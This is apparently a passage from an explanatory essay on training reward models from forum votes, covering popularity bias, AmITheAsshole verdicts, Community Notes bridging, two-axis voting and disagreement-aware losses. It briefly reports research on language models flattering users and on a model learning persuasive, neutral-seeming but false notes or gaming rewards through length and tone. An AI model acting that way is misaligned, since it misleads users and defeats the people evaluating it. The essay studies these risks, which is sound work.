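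A comment's score was the strongest predictor of whether the tool used it. The median comment it used scored higher than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it passed over. With the other measured features held constant, ranking one standard deviation higher by score multiplied a comment's odds of being used by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%.

Early comments also had an advantage. The comments the tool used appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Only 0.53% of the selected comments had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments collected. Comments that Reddit marked as controversial were about one-sixth as common among the selected comments as among all comments. An argument that most of a board dislikes is therefore unlikely to reach someone who reads only the AI's answer.

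The audit can't show whether the tool uses the scores or picks comments with features that voters also like. Both the tool and the voters favoured formal writing, for instance. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments, but the tool was less likely to use a toxic comment than a polite one with a similar score and position. The tool's answers contained about 17% more hedging language than the comments they quoted, so this popularity bias did not make the wording more confident.

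This is the closest evidence here to real forum votes, but the tool selects comments from a forum, and the audit didn't examine reward training. The boards also mainly covered money, health, work and relationships, not politics.

Language models can lose minority arguments when they summarise, so a missing argument doesn't prove that training on votes removed it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked 1,000 people for their views on each of two questions and whether they thought they were in the minority. Every model tested represented the minority's opinions less well in its summaries. The gap in the study's representativeness score was as large as 0.08 on tariff policy but only about 0.02 on a more open-ended question. To show that votes cause omissions, researchers would need to find that a model omits more minority arguments after being trained on votes.

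### Verdicts on r/AmITheAsshole

Researchers also use forum votes to decide what counts as a correct answer. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were to blame. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of flattery in language models, uses the community's verdicts as ground truth for moral judgement. If the community blames the poster and the model doesn't, the difference may be a sign of flattery.

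Goglia and Vega (2024), in *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads*, explain how the board reaches a verdict on a poster's story. Readers write comments that blame the poster, the other people in the story, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Other readers upvote the judgements they agree with, and the judgement with the most support after 18 hours becomes the official verdict. An upvote there is supposed to express agreement, so the verdict is a reasonable record of what the board's voters think. It doesn't establish whether they are right, and early comments have longer to collect votes.

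A split vote makes the verdict much less useful as ground truth. Suppose 55% of voters blame the poster. A test that treats the majority verdict as the truth would mark the other 45% wrong. A model that clears the poster in half of such cases is only five percentage points more lenient than the voters. If it clears half of the posters whom 90% of voters blamed, it is 40 points more lenient, which is much stronger evidence of flattery.

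The voters who settle a split case may also be unusual. Goglia and Vega studied 6,366 popular threads and found that when people disagreed more, they wrote more comments but were less inclined to give a clear judgement. The verdict in those threads depends more on the people who were willing to choose.

Researchers can test a model for flattery without relying on the community's verdict by telling it the same story twice, once as the poster and once as the other person. A model that blames only the person not telling the story both times has contradicted itself. This test doesn't measure conformity, and a model trained on the board's votes might do well on it, because voters often tell posters that they were in the wrong.

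### Political lean without partisan voters

Reward models can develop a political lean even when nobody has voted on their training data, so a lean in a model trained on votes may not come from the voters. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including scientific questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and removed the little political content they found.

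Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher rewards on average. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left. The lean was strong on climate and energy, but on taxes both groups of models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

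Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the results, for example if false and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not". A simple model using only short word sequences reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but not on the others. The cause remains uncertain, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have written better arguments for one side.

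A language model's pretraining text is another possible cause. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political positions in training documents with those of three families of models. Most models' positions correlated strongly with the balance of opinion in the documents, even before developers tuned the models on preferences.

Later work also makes it harder to call reward models left-leaning. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the South who had less formal education. Elle and Fulay and colleagues both tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so their methods probably explain part of the difference in results. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposing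 statements got the higher reward, while Elle converted the rewards for all the answers to a question into percentages. Under Elle's method, a model with weak preferences would give all the answers similar percentages, and so would match the group whose opinions were most evenly spread.

Reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Llama or Gemma, and had them score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions ranked words about individual success and freedom relatively higher, and the Gemma versions did the same for words about love and relationships. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove this difference, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The study didn't measure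 left-right politics, but it shows why comparing two finished reward models can't reveal what the voters contributed. To measure the voters' contribution, researchers have to start from the same language model and change only the votes, as Törnberg and colleagues did with artificial voters.

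## Ways to separate disagreement from low quality

The exposure corrections described earlier leave agreement mixed in with quality because they don't use information about what voters meant or which side they were on. A site can learn what voters meant by asking them about quality and agreement separately, a change that can fix the problem as well as test for it. If the site keeps individual voting records, a developer can also check whether an answer's support came from one side or both. If neither option is available, developers can pay annotators to apply written criteria, or use labels that record how far people disagreed.

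### Separate votes for worth and agreement

In 2022, LessWrong began giving readers two votes on each comment. Readers use the overall vote to judge whether the comment contributes to the conversation and whether they want to see more like it, and the agreement vote to record whether they share its position. The site shows both scores, but only the overall vote affects the author's karma and the comment's place on the page.

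The developers wanted readers to be able to express mixed reactions. A reader may reject an argument but find it useful, or accept a conclusion but think the comment defends it badly. Keeping agreement out of karma also means authors gain less by repeating what everyone already believes. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, adopted the design about two months later.

Suppose the gun owners' board had this system. The careful answer about waiting periods might get an overall score of 30 and an agreement score of −50, while the careless one might get 10 overall and 60 for agreement. A developer who built the preference pair from the overall scores would label the careful answer as preferred. The developer could still use the agreement scores to find contested questions.

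The second button can be enough to correct the label even if it only reduces the influence of agreement on the overall vote. On the earlier board with a 70–30 split, the better answer lost when voters gave agreement a weight of 0.5. If the button lowered that weight to 0.2, the better answer would average 0.52 and its rival 0.48, so the label would be right. On a more one-sided board, the weight would have to fall further.

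The main objection is that one judgement may influence the other. When LessWrong introduced the system, one user said that agreement should affect a comment's rank, and that their own votes had roughly reflected how glad they were to see a comment multiplied by how much they agreed with it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another user expected to vote the same way on both scales in the vast majority of cases. But the two scores can differ. One early LessWrong comment scored +8 overall and −9 for agreement, which its author found confusing and discouraging.

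These are anecdotes, and even a high correlation between the two scores wouldn't prove that the system had failed, because a well-supported conclusion should score well on both. A more informative test would count how often the same person upvotes a comment and disagrees with it. The totals can't show this, since the eight points and the minus nine may have come from different people.

### A "Respect" button

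Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, in *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, tested whether a button's wording changes how people treat comments from the other side. They randomly assigned 780 American adults to one of two news stories. One was about a right-to-work law in Michigan, which lets employees keep their jobs without paying union dues. The other was about a lesbian Republican. Below each story were four left-leaning and four right-leaning comments, each with a button. The button said "Like" for a third of the participants, "Recommend" for another third and "Respect" for the rest.

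The Center for Media Engagement, which published the team's report in 2013, gives the results for each group of comments.

| Comments | Effect of "Respect" compared with "Like" |
|---|---|
| In favour of right-to-work laws | Clicks depended less on the reader's own view |
| Against right-to-work laws | No difference |
| In favour of gay rights | More clicks whatever the reader's view (1.69 per person instead of 1.02) |
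| Against gay rights | More clicks from supporters of gay rights |

With a "Like" button, the coefficient linking readers' support for right-to-work laws to their clicks on comments in favour of those laws was 0.69. With a "Respect" button, it fell by about two-thirds, to 0.22. For comments against gay rights, the link between readers' views and clicks almost disappeared with "Respect", but the difference from "Like" was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

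So the wording can weaken the link between agreement and approval, but it didn't do so reliably. Both improvements involved right-leaning comments. The experiment replaced one button with another rather than offering two at once, so it tests the wording of the overall vote better than it tests LessWrong's design. Stroud and colleagues also didn't compare the clicks with ratings of the comments' quality, and someone may "respect" a poorly argued comment for its sincerity.

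### Inferring viewpoints from voting records

Another way to separate disagreement from low quality is to infer each voter's viewpoint from their other votes. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, does this with bridging, which requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. Users write notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X first used majority rule to choose which notes to display and later replaced it with bridging, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta's version has the same requirement, according to the company's page *Community Notes*.

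The core of X's system predicts each rating with this equation:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms have these meanings:

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's generosity. Some people call most notes helpful, and this term stops a note from benefiting because generous people happened to rate it.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.
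- i_n, the note's intercept, is the part of its appeal that the other terms don't explain. X uses it as the measure of helpfulness.

The system infers people's positions on the scale from their ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with arbitrary positions and adjusts all the terms together until the predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. People who rate the same notes similarly end up close to each other on the scale.

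Suppose two notes have 100 ratings each, 80 of them "helpful". The baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the model has placed one camp at +1 and the other at −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first camp | 40 of 50 | 80 of 80 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second camp | 40 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's position, f_n | 0 | 0.5 |
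| Note's intercept, i_n | 0.3 | 0 |

Both camps rate note A at 0.8 on average, so viewpoint explains nothing and the whole 0.3 above the baseline goes into the intercept. For note B, the equation has to predict 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second:

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.

The only solution is f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0. Note B's average was high only because more of its supporters rated it.

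Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the intercept as the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the baseline, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. For note B, a supporter's rating leaves 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and an opponent's leaves 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

When a note has few ratings, the model also relies on penalties that discourage large values. In X's published code, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints. Suppose a note has six ratings, all "helpful". If three come from each camp, its intercept is about 0.49. If all six come from one camp, either quality or viewpoint could explain them. The model attributes most of the approval to viewpoint because the penalty there is smaller, and the intercept is only about 0.08.

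X displays a note if its intercept is high enough and it passes several other checks. One check is that the note's position must be less than 0.5 from zero, which excludes notes that lean far to one side. The full system combines several models, so no single number decides the outcome. Outsiders can still reproduce the results because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced them and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

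### Bridging on a forum

Bridging would correct the label for the two answers about waiting periods. When both answers had equal exposure, the careless one got more upvotes because the board had four times as many opponents of waiting periods as supporters. With each camp weighted equally, the careful answer has an average upvote rate of 12.5% (5% from opponents and 20% from supporters), compared with 8.5% for the careless one (15% from opponents and 2% from supporters).

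A developer can't calculate bridged scores from public forum data. Notes A and B both have 80 approvals and 20 disapprovals, so even separate counts of upvotes and downvotes wouldn't distinguish them. The method needs a record of how each person voted on each item, and the same people must have voted on many of the same items. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people, keeping only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten votes, so many would have too few for a reliable estimate. Reddit or Stack Exchange could calculate bridged scores from their internal records and release the scores without revealing individual votes.

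A one-sided board causes a further difficulty. The example with notes A and B treated the camps' positions as known, but the model must learn the scale's midpoint from the same ratings. Suppose 80% of raters belong to the camp that likes note B, and the model puts zero at the average rater. The camps are then at +0.4 and −1.6. These positions fit the ratings just as well, but note B's intercept rises to 0.3, the same as note A's. The penalties determine which fit results, and it may not be the one that treats the camps equally.

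Careless ratings are also a problem, even after viewpoint is removed. In X's model, a random rating has as much direct influence on a note's intercept as a considered one. Goyal, Arora and Goel therefore weight each rater by how well their ratings track the quality estimates once viewpoint is removed. On widely rated notes, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so this shows only that their version agrees with the system's own estimates sooner.

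Other evidence suggests that cross-camp ratings do reflect quality, and that supporters and opponents of a conclusion can both recognise good sourcing. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, while links to highly biased sources on either side reduced those odds.

### Training a model on bridged ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using these ratings to train language models that write notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). It would work in four steps:

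1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would rate a note.
2. Have the language model write a note, and predict those ratings for it.
3. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected intercept, i_n.
4. Use that intercept as the reward.

An ordinary reward model trained on vote scores has no information about which voters disagreed. In RLCF, the reward model keeps the different viewpoints separate until the third step, so a note that pleases one group and angers the other gets a low reward. Human raters would still decide which notes X displays.

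Li and colleagues present RLCF as a research direction and report no training results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, training on citation signals.

Li and colleagues name two risks that apply equally to chatbots. The first is that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that appear neutral but are false, and both camps would approve of them if raters couldn't spot the errors. The insecure Stack Overflow answers show how this can happen, since bridging can't correct a mistake that people on every side make. The second is that all the notes converge on a bland, inoffensive style. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that take a new approach, but that wouldn't make the notes more accurate.

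### True but divisive answers

The strongest reason to be cautious about bridging is that one camp may reject a true statement. In the example above, a note that everyone in the first camp calls helpful and everyone in the second calls unhelpful gets an intercept of zero, even if it is perfectly accurate. The first camp can't rate it above 1 to make up for the second camp's zeros.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displays only about 10% of proposed notes, and that many accurate but politically sensitive notes fail to get enough support across groups. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the rate depended heavily on the topic. X published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Notes on divisive topics may also be worse on average, so we can't attribute the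 whole gap to the requirement for support across groups.

*Rated Not Helpful* (2024), a report on misleading election claims by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives a more direct figure. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, the report found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be published. But this figure doesn't separate notes that one camp rejected from notes that too few people rated, and only the first kind are cases of bridging suppressing a divisive truth.

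Andreou and Sirivianos make this distinction by looking at notes with at least 100 ratings. They also tested whether one scale of viewpoints is enough by comparing how well models with different numbers of scales predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no scale, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second scale therefore captures a real disagreement, while a third adds almost nothing. The first scale appears to be left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were the furthest out on it.

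Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second scale but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Many of the unpublished notes divided people who trust institutions from people who don't. An accurate note that relies on official vaccine statistics could easily be one of them.

Adding a second scale to the model wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts were low with either one scale or two. Some may simply be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them, and the answer depends on what the score is used for. X may reasonably prefer to display nothing when people disagree, but a chatbot has to answer. If its reward is a bridged score, it may learn to avoid saying that waiting periods probably prevent suicides, even when the evidence supports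 that claim.

A developer could limit this damage by pairing only answers with similar positions on the viewpoint scale. If both answers conclude that waiting periods work, opponents' dislike of that conclusion lowers both scores, so the difference in their intercepts is a better measure of quality. The reward model would then learn which answers argue well for each side, but not which side has the better evidence.

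### Written criteria

Developers can ask annotators to judge separately whether an answer quotes its sources accurately, uses relevant evidence, replies to the best objection and claims no more confidence than the evidence allows. The careful answer about waiting periods would score well on all four, and the careless one would fail at least the second and third. Annotators can also read both answers in full, in random order and without seeing any votes, which removes herding and unequal exposure.

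Models tuned on HelpSteer3, whose annotators follow written guidelines, did better than models tuned on SHP. But the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the guidelines or test contested questions.

Written criteria have drawbacks besides the expense of paying annotators. They can miss qualities that readers recognise but can't easily describe, as Spangher and colleagues found with stories. Whoever writes them must also decide what counts as relevant evidence or a serious objection. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that Community Notes raters judged the same biased content differently depending on their own politics, and a checklist might not prevent this. A developer can test for it by recording the annotators' views and having people from both sides score the same answers. If opponents of waiting periods consistently find the evidence in the careful answer less relevant than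 supporters do, the criterion is still partly measuring agreement.

### Labels that record disagreement

A label can also record how divided people were. Padmakumar and colleagues, whose tests of an existing reward model appeared earlier, tried this as a remedy. They had the language model Llama 3 choose between the two answers in each training pair ten times, and used its choices to estimate how much people would disagree. They turned the split into a margin m, which is 1 when all ten choices match, 0.8 when they divide 9 to 1, and 0 when they divide evenly. Then they subtracted the margin inside the usual loss:

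loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

When both answers have the same reward, the loss is about 0.69 for an evenly divided pair and about 1.31 for a unanimous one. In a unanimous pair, the preferred answer's reward has to be one point higher before the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart for pairs on which people would agree.

The researchers tested the old and new models against the same annotators' estimates. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers, but stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain for prompts with several answers came on datasets the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but that comparison used only 34 pairs.

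The improvement in predicting preferences is modest, and Padmakumar and colleagues didn't test whether a language model trained with these rewards writes better answers. The method also doesn't teach the reward model that a divided pair is a tie. When m is 0, the formula is the ordinary loss, which still favours whichever answer is labelled "preferred". A target probability of 50%, which Cho and colleagues' method uses for similar vote scores, would teach a tie directly. The disagreement was also Llama's guess, and it may misjudge how people would divide.

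Even a perfect record of how people split doesn't show why. They may divide 5 to 5 between two excellent answers with opposite conclusions, or between two equally careless ones. In both cases, the label trains the reward model to prefer neither answer, which prevents false confidence but doesn't help it recognise a good one. To teach it that, developers need to combine the record of disagreement with a separate judgement of quality.

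### What each method needs and repairs

| Method | Data needed | Premise it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes | A second score for each answer | A vote judges quality | Agreement may still influence the overall vote |
| Bridging | Individual votes by people who rated many of the same items | The total speaks for the model's users | One camp can block an accurate answer |
| Written criteria | Trained annotators and guidelines | A vote judges quality; voters judge independently; readers saw both answers equally | Expensive, and annotators have opinions too |
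| Labels that record disagreement | Several judgements of each pair | The total speaks for the model's users | The split doesn't show why people disagreed |

Bridging helps with only part of the fourth premise. It stops the larger camp from winning by numbers alone, but the voters may still not resemble the model's users. On Community Notes, a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings. Bridging and the use of two vote scales also do little to address the second and third premises, since people can copy earlier votes on either scale and can't rate answers they never see.

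A forum that records each person's separate votes on quality and agreement could combine the first two methods. Voters would state whether they agreed with an answer, so a developer wouldn't have to infer their viewpoints from other votes. The developer could then compare rival answers by the share of dissenting readers who still voted them up. This test would be hard to pass, and a few habitually generous voters could distort it unless the calculation also included a term like i_u.

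None of these methods ensures that the fifth premise holds. A reward model trained on better labels can still learn to predict them from an answer's length or tone, so developers would need to test it on pairs where the longer or more polished answer is worse.
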